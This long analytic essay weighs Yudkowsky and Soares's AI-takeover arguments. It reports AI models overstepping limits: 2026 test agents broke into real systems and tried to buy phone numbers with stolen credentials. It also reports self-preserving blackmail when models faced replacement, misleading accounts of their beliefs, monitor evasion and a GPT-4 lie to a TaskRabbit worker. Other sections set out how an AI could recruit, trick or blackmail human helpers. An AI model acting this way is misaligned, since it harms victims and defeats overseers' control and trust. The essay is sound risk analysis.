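Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points to another difference. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what a generation learned is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in how common each inherited trait is remains. Pope is writing about abilities, but the point also applies to goals. Evolution shaped what people want only through their genes and could not correct anything a particular person came to care about, whereas training directly changes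 the numbers that produce a model's behaviour.

Both differences are real, and they make AI goals easier to steer than human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the advantage is large enough. They write in the book that if every complication showed up early and had an easy fix, their warning would only be that everyone dies "if any fool builds it". They expect some complications to stay hidden until an AI has reflected on its own goals or built a successor. MIRI adds that when developers reject models with dangerous-looking thoughts, they may train a model to hide those thoughts rather than stop having them. No test can reproduce the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could take over. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

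The board-game comparison assumes that the AI already has goals it would want to hide. If its goals are good enough by the time it understands that it is being tested, the test misses nothing important. So a lot depends on how early in training a model's goals form and how soon it can conceal them, and the comparison with evolution can't settle either question.

In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier argues that growing AIs may make them less alien. The most advanced models learned from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. When chatbots have harmed people, their motives have been fairly easy to understand. Some flatter users into dependency, for example, and flattery raises engagement and profits. Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, and such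 open hostility has since become very rare. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand. Since he reached the same conclusion about crafted AIs as about grown ones, she suspects that the conclusion has little to do with how AIs are made.

A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky's earlier argument was a different one, that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand. The researcher also doubts that Collier can know what motivated Sydney, or whether it had motives at all. That doubt is fair, but if it holds, Yudkowsky and Soares can't tell from Sydney's behaviour that its motives were alien either.

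Collier complains more broadly that the book leaves its most important premises unexplained. It claims that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She thinks this makes sense only if that AI is radically different from all earlier models, a jump the book barely argues for. The MIRI researcher answers that the claim doesn't depend on such a jump. People might have only one chance to deflect an asteroid, no matter how much they had learned from earlier spacecraft, and lessons from weaker AIs could likewise be useful but not enough. Collier replied in the comments that the book sets out to show that current techniques will fail, but shows only that they might. She said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

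Collier has the stronger argument about whether the book's certainty is justified. The asteroid example explains why a mistake would be so serious, but it doesn't show that a mistake is likely. The likelihood depends on how much of what engineers learn from weaker models still applies to stronger ones, and the MIRI researcher says it is hard to judge whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be much like current models.

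### How much power a goal needs

An AI can want some resources without wanting all of them, just as people who want money rarely try to rob the central bank. Mathematicians and philosophers have tried to state the link between goals and power more precisely. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* lists an early attempt from 2015 by Benson-Tilsen and the book's co-author Soares.

A toy example shows both the appeal of such theorems and their weakness. Suppose the world can turn out in ten ways and an AI ranks them at random. If being switched off leads to one of the ten and staying on keeps the other nine open, the AI's favourite is among those nine 90 percent of the time, so it usually has a reason to stay on. Now suppose the AI could reach nine of the ten outcomes by cooperating with people and would have to seize control to get the tenth. Then it has a motive to seize control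 only 10 percent of the time. The result therefore depends on how much of what an AI wants it could get with people's consent, and on whether training picks goals at random, which it plainly doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the second version of the example is far too generous. They expect an AI to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and they expect some of these preferences to be impossible to satisfy fully, so that more matter and energy would always help. Suppose each preference independently has a 1 percent chance of being like this. An AI with a hundred preferences would then have a 63 percent chance of having at least one that can't be fully satisfied, and an AI with a thousand would almost certainly have one.

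This is a good reply, but it leaves out that a preference that can never be fully satisfied still has to be weighed against the AI's other preferences. Those might include a reluctance to harm people or overstep its instructions, if training instilled one. The choice then also depends on the risk of trying to take control. A weak AI that tries and fails will lose everything, so even a strong preference might not make the attempt worthwhile. For a superintelligence that was sure to win, a weak preference would be enough unless another preference weighed against it. The argument is therefore strongest for the very powerful AIs the book is about, and much weaker for any AI people can study today.

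The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" is misleading, because animals carry their drives everywhere while an AI has a narrow target that depends on its context. Leave a language model alone, he writes, and it will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". A model with no task does sit there, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests where it faced replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares list this among the worrying cases on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. The ball on the hill also shows that an AI could resist being switched off without any urge to survive. Boudry's point about narrowness is harder to answer. An AI that only wants to finish a report by five o'clock has no use for a factory that takes a year to build. It would need an aim that outlasts the task, and training on tasks that last an afternoon may never produce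 one. However, companies are trying to build AIs for much longer tasks, and success at those would weaken Boudry's objection.

### The models of 2026

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, objects more bluntly that nobody needs to argue from evolution any more, because there is now direct evidence of how AIs behave in situations their training did not cover. Anthropic supplied some in September 2026, when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and find a secret piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

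In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to register the email address. It tried to buy a number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to use instead. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened the account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

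Nobody had told Mythos 5 to acquire money or a phone number. It tried to get them because they would help it reach the secret text, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to come to want resources. The secret text, however, was what the testers had asked for. Anthropic found that its models never pursued any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other AIs or tried to conceal what they had done. It concluded that the models were reckless, meaning that they kept going even when someone might get hurt, and that their reasoning was biased, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

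The model's biased reasoning is more troubling than its recklessness. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same computer outputs one at a time. When researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now regrets relying on what Claude said it believed. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI's good words may not match its actual drives, as happened here, although the drive in this case was to finish the job rather than a taste for gibberish.

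The other models behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. It may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

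The absence of concealment is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that models like these would hide their misbehaviour for some later gain, and that such a model would have done so in one incident out of five. Four incidents without concealment would lower that 50 percent to about 29 percent. If a scheming model would conceal things only one time in twenty, because it is still bad at it or rarely sees a reason to, the figure falls only to 45 percent. The four incidents also leave out a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's models,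 and that the actions included attempts to create fake online identities. Deceiving strangers to finish a task takes some of the same skills as hiding a goal from one's makers, though the two are not the same.

Anthropic's findings about its training partly support Kraus. The company had built practice tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. Staff found the version without them more usable, and alignment tests showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released that version. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8, and the released model about 4.1. So engineers could correct the fault, as evolution never could, but they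 had an early form of the remedy before release and left it out.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had similar trouble when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for its Astra model, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Axios quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The company restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It also began to monitor everything that Astra and similar models do, including their written reasoning, and introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone uses it inside the company.

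OpenAI did stop training and tighten its rules, as Kraus would expect, but only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. How well the new checks would work with a stronger model depends on whether testers can still see what it is doing, and GPT-6 Astra is a bad sign. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by OpenAI's own evaluations, the model follows safety restrictions more than its predecessor did, but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor and that it can sometimes evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. Mythos 5 also evaded a monitor, apparently without trying. During the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the events as not real. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

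None of these models had a long-term goal of its own that anyone could find, so they are poor evidence that a superintelligence would have one. They are better evidence that a company can reward success in training, get an AI that pursues it further than anyone intended, and fail to notice before release. Anthropic thinks its current methods can probably fix the faults it found, but still calls the alignment of extremely powerful models "an unsolved technical challenge". A far stronger system with Mythos 5's habits would be dangerous even without hidden goals, because it would be much better at getting the money, the phone number and whatever else its task seemed to need.

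## How a program could get people to act for it

Claude Mythos 5 never got the phone number it was looking for, though anyone with a spare phone could have provided one in a minute, as a favour or for a few dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more capable AI to turn to people routinely, because people already have the bank accounts, hands and door keys that software lacks.

A program could get people to act for it by asking, paying, tricking or blackmailing them, and the *If Anyone Builds It* website gives an example of a fifth method, loyalty. The methods differ in what the helper has to believe and in what might expose the plan.

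| Means | What the helper has to believe | What could expose the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The request is harmless, or worth doing as a favour | The helper mentions it to someone who finds it odd |
| Paying | The money will arrive and the job is legal | Payment records, identity checks, a customer nobody can meet |
| Tricking | A false story about who is asking, or why | Any fact that contradicts the story |
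| Blackmailing | The threat is real, and obeying will end it | The victim, who knows from the start that an enemy exists |
| Inspiring loyalty | The AI deserves help, or will return it later | Friends and relatives who notice a change, or the helper's own boasting |

An AI could also win people's loyalty without lying to them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines AIs telling possible allies that they will probably "end up in charge somehow" and will then treat their friends better. This offer might be sincere. Someone who accepts it knows whom they are helping and why, so no later discovery will put them off. But the AI has to reveal its plan to make the offer, and it may pick the wrong person.

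### One ordinary job

An AI could get most useful jobs done with a much smaller lie than the one in LADbible's headline, and some with no lie at all. Suppose it wants a room full of computers that nobody will switch off. It could hire one person to sign a lease, an electrician to put in heavier cables and a courier to deliver the machines, and tell all of them the truth about the work. The electrician would be putting in cables at the usual rate for a tenant who pays the rent. The electrician wouldn't know what the computers were for, but electricians seldom ask about that.

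A lie about the task itself is easy to catch, because the helper can see the work. The purpose is much harder to check, and the AI may not have to lie about it. People assume that a customer who writes polite emails and pays on time is a person or a company. Karnofsky points out that if human allies rent the servers and buy the land, an AI's headquarters would officially be human property, which would make it hard for the authorities to spot. He also mentions workers who manufacture robots without knowing that the software has a back door.

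This works less well when the product looks dangerous. The Spectator describes a possibility from the book in which an AI emails a laboratory instructions and payment for a plague that only the AI can cure. A biologist who reads the order may recognise that it is dangerous, whereas an electrician couldn't tell from a wiring plan what the wiring was for. The AI would then have to split the order between laboratories, disguise it, or find someone who doesn't care.

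A small early case involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A reader commenting on a review of the book in The Argument, an online magazine, recalls that GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by asking a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it was a person with a vision impairment. The worker knew what the job was, and GPT-4 lied only about who wanted it done. Solving a CAPTCHA takes a few seconds and has no downside for the worker, so the case is weak evidence that people would take jobs they had reason to hesitate over.

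### The authors' examples

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that someone can direct others without being in the room, but a boss in prison usually built his organisation while he was free, and his men know him, fear his friends and expect him back. An AI that starts without money or a reputation has to acquire both before anyone takes its orders, which is why Sable spends two months on scams and freelance work.

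Yudkowsky and Soares's example of loyalty is GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that flattered its users. They write that when OpenAI turned it off, partly to replace it with something less flattering, users "turned out in droves" to demand it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. GPT-4o had not been trying to win supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine an AI that was. The users were complaining to a company about a product they missed, as people have also done with soft drinks. But they were objecting to switching off an AI, which is the decision people would most need to be free to make.

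A few people have gone much further for a chatbot. The Spectator reports that a chatbot called Big Sis Billie persuaded an elderly man in New Jersey to travel to New York City to meet her. He fell in the dark while rushing for his train and died after three days in intensive care. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites people with "AI psychosis", who act out of character and in the interest of an AI persona. These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can strongly influence someone, but weaker evidence that it could use that person for a long, exact and secret piece of work. Someone in that state is likely to worry their family, and may not be able to follow a laboratory protocol.

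The other two examples involve getting people to turn up somewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one language model caused hundreds of people to arrive for a Halloween parade that did not exist, "without even trying", and that others planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Unlike the parade crowd, who believed something false, guests at a storytelling event could know everything about it and still want to come. Neither outing took much more than an evening. A misprinted poster could have drawn the same crowd to the parade, so that example mostly shows how readily people act on what they read.

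### Talking a gatekeeper round

Yudkowsky was interested in this question long before chatbots could hold a conversation. People told him that engineers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to the outside, until they knew it was safe. He replied that the AI would talk the engineers into letting it out. When people said that no words could make them do that, he offered to play the AI.

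Yudkowsky played twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Each game was a private text chat lasting at least two hours. He would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end. Both gatekeepers let him out.

Yudkowsky wrote down full rules only after the second game, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules in both. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily opens the box. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "you are out" doesn't count. The gatekeeper can resist with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, but has to keep talking. Both players must keep everything but the result secret unless they agree otherwise.

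Some of the rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to open the box and cannot consult anyone else. The AI player also decides what is true inside the game, so if the AI hands over a cure for cancer, the cure works. A real laboratory could test the cure and require several people to approve releasing the AI. Yudkowsky suggested trying the game with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have the time to run it.

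Three more games followed, against people who staked thousands of dollars. In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose". The Spectator's account of the experiments leaves out the losses. He had won both earlier games, which had low stakes, so his total was three wins in five. The gatekeeper who released him in the high-stakes game he won has since said that he went in intending to be indifferent to the money. With so few games the pattern may be chance, but it fits the idea that people with a strong reason to refuse usually manage to.

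Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read them and decide that they would have held out. This also means that nobody else can judge what he did. He may have found an argument that would work on the guard of a real AI, or one that works only in a game, such as that a surprising result would make people take the danger seriously. His only hint is that there was "no super-clever special trick". He fairly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

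Yudkowsky's results have some value as evidence because he worked under handicaps that a real AI would not have: he is not a superintelligence, and he had only one evening. If a gatekeeper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any particular day, the chance of giving in at least once over three years is about two in three. This assumes that the days are independent, but someone who has refused for a year may well find it easier to keep refusing.

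The idea of an AI sealed in a box is now rather outdated, because companies give their models access to customers and the internet from the start. An AI seeking help can therefore try to persuade many people instead of one determined guard.

### How persuasive AI is now

Researchers have measured persuasion much more carefully than Yudkowsky could. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. A control group did not have this conversation. The most persuasive model in ordinary use, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by nearly 12 points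 on average. The researchers estimate that combining all the best methods would move people by about 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

Models told to supply facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. But in the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

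A year later the same group compared AIs with people who persuade for a living. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AIs moved people by 4.6 points more than that. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Of the 275 human persuaders in these first two studies, none was reliably better than the AIs.

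The AIs seem to have won by writing more, and faster. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did only as well as the coached debaters. This matters for the book's argument because it suggests that the AIs didn't understand how to change a mind any better than the debaters did. An AI that writes emails to a laboratory would keep some of this advantage, but long messages wouldn't help with a busy person who stops reading after two lines.

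Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this on 14,779 people. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not those that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

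That would help an AI looking for helpers, since it would only have to find people who already half agree and give them a push, not convert its opponents. Signing a petition takes very little effort, though. When the trials gave people a more effortful task, clicking a button up to 100 times to raise money, the AI got 2.3 more clicks out of them. Even that small effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one petition about child poverty.

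In the trials with experts, the AI also raised more money than the humans did. Eighteen professional fundraisers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effects on political opinions also faded. Five to ten months after those conversations, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to roughly zero.

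The fading matters less when an AI needs someone to act only once. Save the Children kept the money, and a parcel stays delivered even if the courier later changes their mind. But if a person had to guard a secret for two years, the AI would have to keep talking to them. It might manage that, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

All these participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and nobody asked them to do anything illegal or frightening. The trials are good evidence that AI can get strangers to do small, harmless things more often than experts can, but they can't show how many people would give a stranger the key to a laboratory.

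### Blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 would use threats. The company put the model in a fictional firm with access to internal emails, from which it learned that the firm was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers also encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair.

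Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. The researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real situations usually offer other options. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone at work, but they show that models from rival companies could all use a secret as leverage.

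The tests also couldn't show whether a real engineer would have given in, because the engineer was fictional. A real victim could confess to his wife, call the police or shut the AI down, and unlike the electrician, he knows that something is wrong. Blackmail suits an AI that needs one particular person, such as the head of a company, and has no other way to influence them. It is a poor way to recruit many people, because each victim has a reason to fight back.

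Anthropic has since trained its models to avoid this behaviour, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to 3 percent. Anthropic got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and asked for advice.

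This is progress, and it counts against the idea that developers can't influence what a model is willing to do. It is less clear how well such training works in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test after practising on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Some of those later models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Anthropic says its checks still can't rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

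### A few helpers, or a factory

Several people who commented on the review in The Argument doubt that intelligence brings much influence. One notes that plenty of academics are cleverer than the people who run the country and get nothing for it. The same reader's five-year-old daughter can't trick her much cleverer parent, but the family's much less clever cats can trick her. Another reader suggests looking at how Albert Einstein got on in politics. Other readers give the usual reply, that the gap between Einstein and a politician is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence.

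That may be so, but the trials don't show persuasion rising steeply with ability. In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that rate held, another ten points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. This is a reason not to assume that a very clever AI could talk anyone into anything, but it isn't a forecast, because better training raised persuasiveness faster than size did. One update to GPT-4o added 3.5 points.

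*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's objection that society, unlike software, notices strange events and pushes back. The post answers that an AI could work through a "portfolio of human proxies" and help them take over a country, as people have done before. But many more people have tried and failed, and those who succeeded usually spent years doing it openly.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another online post, makes a stronger point, that a capable AI could influence a person's colleagues, friends and social media at the same time as the person. None of the trials tested anything close to this, since each participant spent a few minutes with a stranger and then went back to a world the AI didn't control. The modest effects they measured may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive an AI would be if it shaped most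 of what somebody reads.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require an AI that can persuade everyone, however. Kelsey Piper wrote in her review that an AI could probably "effect massive change in the world by paying and persuading humans", and that robots matter only late in the scenario. An average shift of 12 points doesn't show how the most willing person in a million would respond, and a world of 8.3 billion people has about 8,300 people that willing.

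The AI still has to find willing accomplices. Suppose it chooses its prospects so well that one in a hundred knowingly agrees to help. It would have to approach about 500 people to get five accomplices. If each of the 495 who refuse has a 1 percent chance of making a report that somebody follows up, the chance that no report is followed up is less than 1 percent. The AI could improve its odds by sounding people out with innocent requests, or by waiting for users to volunteer. Many of those who refuse might also assume the message is a scam and delete it. But rare skills make the search harder. If a million people have access to a suitable biology laboratory and one in a million of them is willing, there is only one candidate, who may never have used the AI. Paying people who think the work is ordinary avoids most of this trouble, because they don't have to decide whether to help an AI and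 have nothing to report.

A secret robot factory would be a very bad plan for an AI, because a project that needs thousands of people is much harder to hide than one that needs a few. Suppose each person involved has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working out what the project is for and convincing the authorities. The secret would hold 99.5 percent of the time with five helpers, but less than 14 percent of the time with two thousand factory workers, even before counting the suppliers, safety inspectors, insurers and bankers who want to know who the customer is.

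In an open factory, by contrast, the workers know that they are making robots and do it for their wages. The auditors find real customers and accounts that add up. If the only secret is a back door in the control software, a few engineers might be able to find it, but the other two thousand people have nothing to discover. The AI would not have to persuade the workforce. It would need somebody to pay for the factory, and an investor who wanted to sell robots would do that.

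## Why people might build the robots without being tricked

Scott Alexander thinks an AI would easily find investors like that. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that "lol" is now the only reasonable answer to the old assurance that nobody would let an AI near a factory. He expects the first superintelligence to have its pick of "automated factories that VCs [venture capitalists] will compete to build for it". He thinks the book's ingenious schemes for getting around cautious people might work, but that nobody will be cautious enough to make them necessary. He adds that every twist in the Sable story gives readers another chance to stop believing it.

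Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they allow that companies might put AIs in charge of robots without being prompted, and add that the longer AIs take to get smart, the more robots there will be for them to control. They could also defend the schemes, since an AI that could get factories from people trying to refuse could certainly get them from people eager to sell. But readers would have to accept the harder case first, and Alexander's version requires much less faith in what a superintelligence could do.

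If companies hand over the robots willingly, the AI needs little of the trickery in LADbible's headline. Even the buyers know that an AI will run the machines, so it has to hide only that it wants something its makers didn't intend. It may not have to lie about that either, if nobody asks or if, like Mink, it believes what training has taught it to say.

This smaller deception is harder to catch. Banks and inspectors would find nothing wrong with an ordinary order from a real company. Only the AI's developer is well placed to discover a hidden goal, and everybody else relies on the developer's tests. If a model is misaligned and those tests have a one-in-ten chance of missing it, a thousand companies could buy the model and there would still be a one-in-ten chance that all of them end up with a misaligned AI. Collier argues that such details matter because different stories of an AI takeover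 call for different policies. Better fraud controls might have stopped Sable from raising money, but they would not stop a sale that everyone involved wants.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines an AI that plans to make people its servants by convincing them that serving it was their own idea. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earth minerals and connect their weapons to it. Stock then points out that people already do all of this. He doesn't believe in AI doom, and he thinks an AI with such good servants would have little reason to get rid of them. But people would build these things for their own reasons, so anyone watching for manipulation couldn't take the building as a sign that an AI is behind it.

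### Kokotajlo's robot economy

Daniel Kokotajlo described in more detail how this might happen when Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours interviewed him a week before the book came out. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project and led the work on *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo starts with a company that has built superintelligence in its data centres and become extremely rich. The AIs can design almost anything but can't do physical work, so the company buys car factories, or partners with their owners, and converts them to make robots. It would want humanoids, but also mining robots, construction robots, driverless vehicles and machine tools for the next factories. Superintelligences in a data centre would control the robots' arms for each weld and screw.

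Until there were enough robots, the company would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. They would need no training, because a superintelligence would watch through each worker's phone and explain which part goes where. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a kind of "moist robot". As robots took over the work, they would build more factories and more robots. Kokotajlo expects all this to take months rather than decades.

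Governments would also push to build the robots. Kokotajlo expects the United States and China each to fear that the other will let its AIs build weapons and robots first, and so be able to win wars or even overcome nuclear deterrence. Suppose each government puts the risk of losing control of its own AI at 10 percent, and the risk of being conquered if it falls behind at 50 percent. Both then go ahead, and if the two risks of losing control are independent, the chance that at least one government loses control is 19 percent. Both would be safer if neither went ahead, but Kokotajlo thinks they will not trust each other enough to agree to hold back without a way to check that the other is doing so.

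Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, also expect international competition to lead to the use of unsafe robots long before good safeguards exist. They add that an automated army would appeal to an ambitious ruler, because a coup would need the cooperation of only a few people at the top instead of thousands of soldiers. An AI that gave the orders would likewise need far fewer people to cooperate.

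The coached workers are the most useful idea in Kokotajlo's account because they supply human hands, which robot makers can't yet match, though the workers could also go on strike. Coaching would probably suit assembly better than skilled trades, because a beginner can learn which bolt to tighten from phone instructions but can't get the touch for a good weld that way.

A weaker point is Kokotajlo's guess that robots need much the same parts as cars, which the car maker Tesla has in effect tested. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that in May 2026 Tesla stopped making two of its car models at Fremont, California, and turned their production line over to Optimus, its humanoid robot. Tesla did this to make money, without advice from a superintelligence. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors in October 2025 that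 humanoids, unlike cars, had no supply chain, so Tesla would have to make many parts itself. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, he said output would rise only as fast as the "least lucky" of 10,000 different items. China is better placed, and Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, attributes its makers' lead to cheap hardware, heavy state support and a deep supply chain.

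### Musk's "robot army"

Musk used the phrase "robot army" five times on that call, which took place on 22 October 2025, four weeks after LADbible's article. In answer to a question about what stood in the way of selling Optimus, he talked about hands and factories, then about his own position, asking whether he could "just be outset at some point in the future" if he built "this enormous robot army". "Outset" is a transcription error for "ousted", which appears when he repeats the complaint at the end of the call.

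On the same call, Musk described Optimus as a worker that might do five times as much as a person in a year, and called it "the infinite money glitch". He was asking shareholders to approve a pay package that would raise his share of the votes to roughly a quarter. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough votes to have a strong influence, while leaving shareholders able to fire him "if I go insane". According to Tangermann, of the website Futurism, the full payout of $1 trillion depended partly on a million Optimus robots. His remark about an army is therefore good evidence that people have strong commercial reasons to build robots in huge numbers, but it is no evidence that Tesla was planning a military force.

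Musk was worried about which people would control the robots. A quarter of the votes might protect him from other shareholders, but not from a fault in the software that controls the machines. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he described superintelligence combined with humanoid robots as the only path to a good future he could foresee, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). An AI that wanted bodies would have little need to trick Tesla, because its chief executive already plans to provide them.

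### The robots of late 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are, and estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, over five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

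The makers' own figures fit the lower counts better. AgiBot, the largest, says it shipped 9,700 robots in those six months, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that AgiBot's main rival, Unitree, had built about 18,000 in total by August, at least 6,500 of them in 2025. So the two together probably shipped no more than about 21,000 in the half-year. For the 40,000 figure to be right, smaller companies would have had to ship almost half of the total, but ChinaTechNews gives the two leaders about three-quarters of the market. The industry body may be counting robots on wheels, which Unitree leaves out.

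Chinese makers of humanoid robots have grown faster than forecasters expected. Liao (2026) reported in July, in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, that the bank Morgan Stanley had raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000. The business is also starting to make money. Unitree's profit for the first nine months of the year was 387 million yuan, nearly four times the figure a year earlier.

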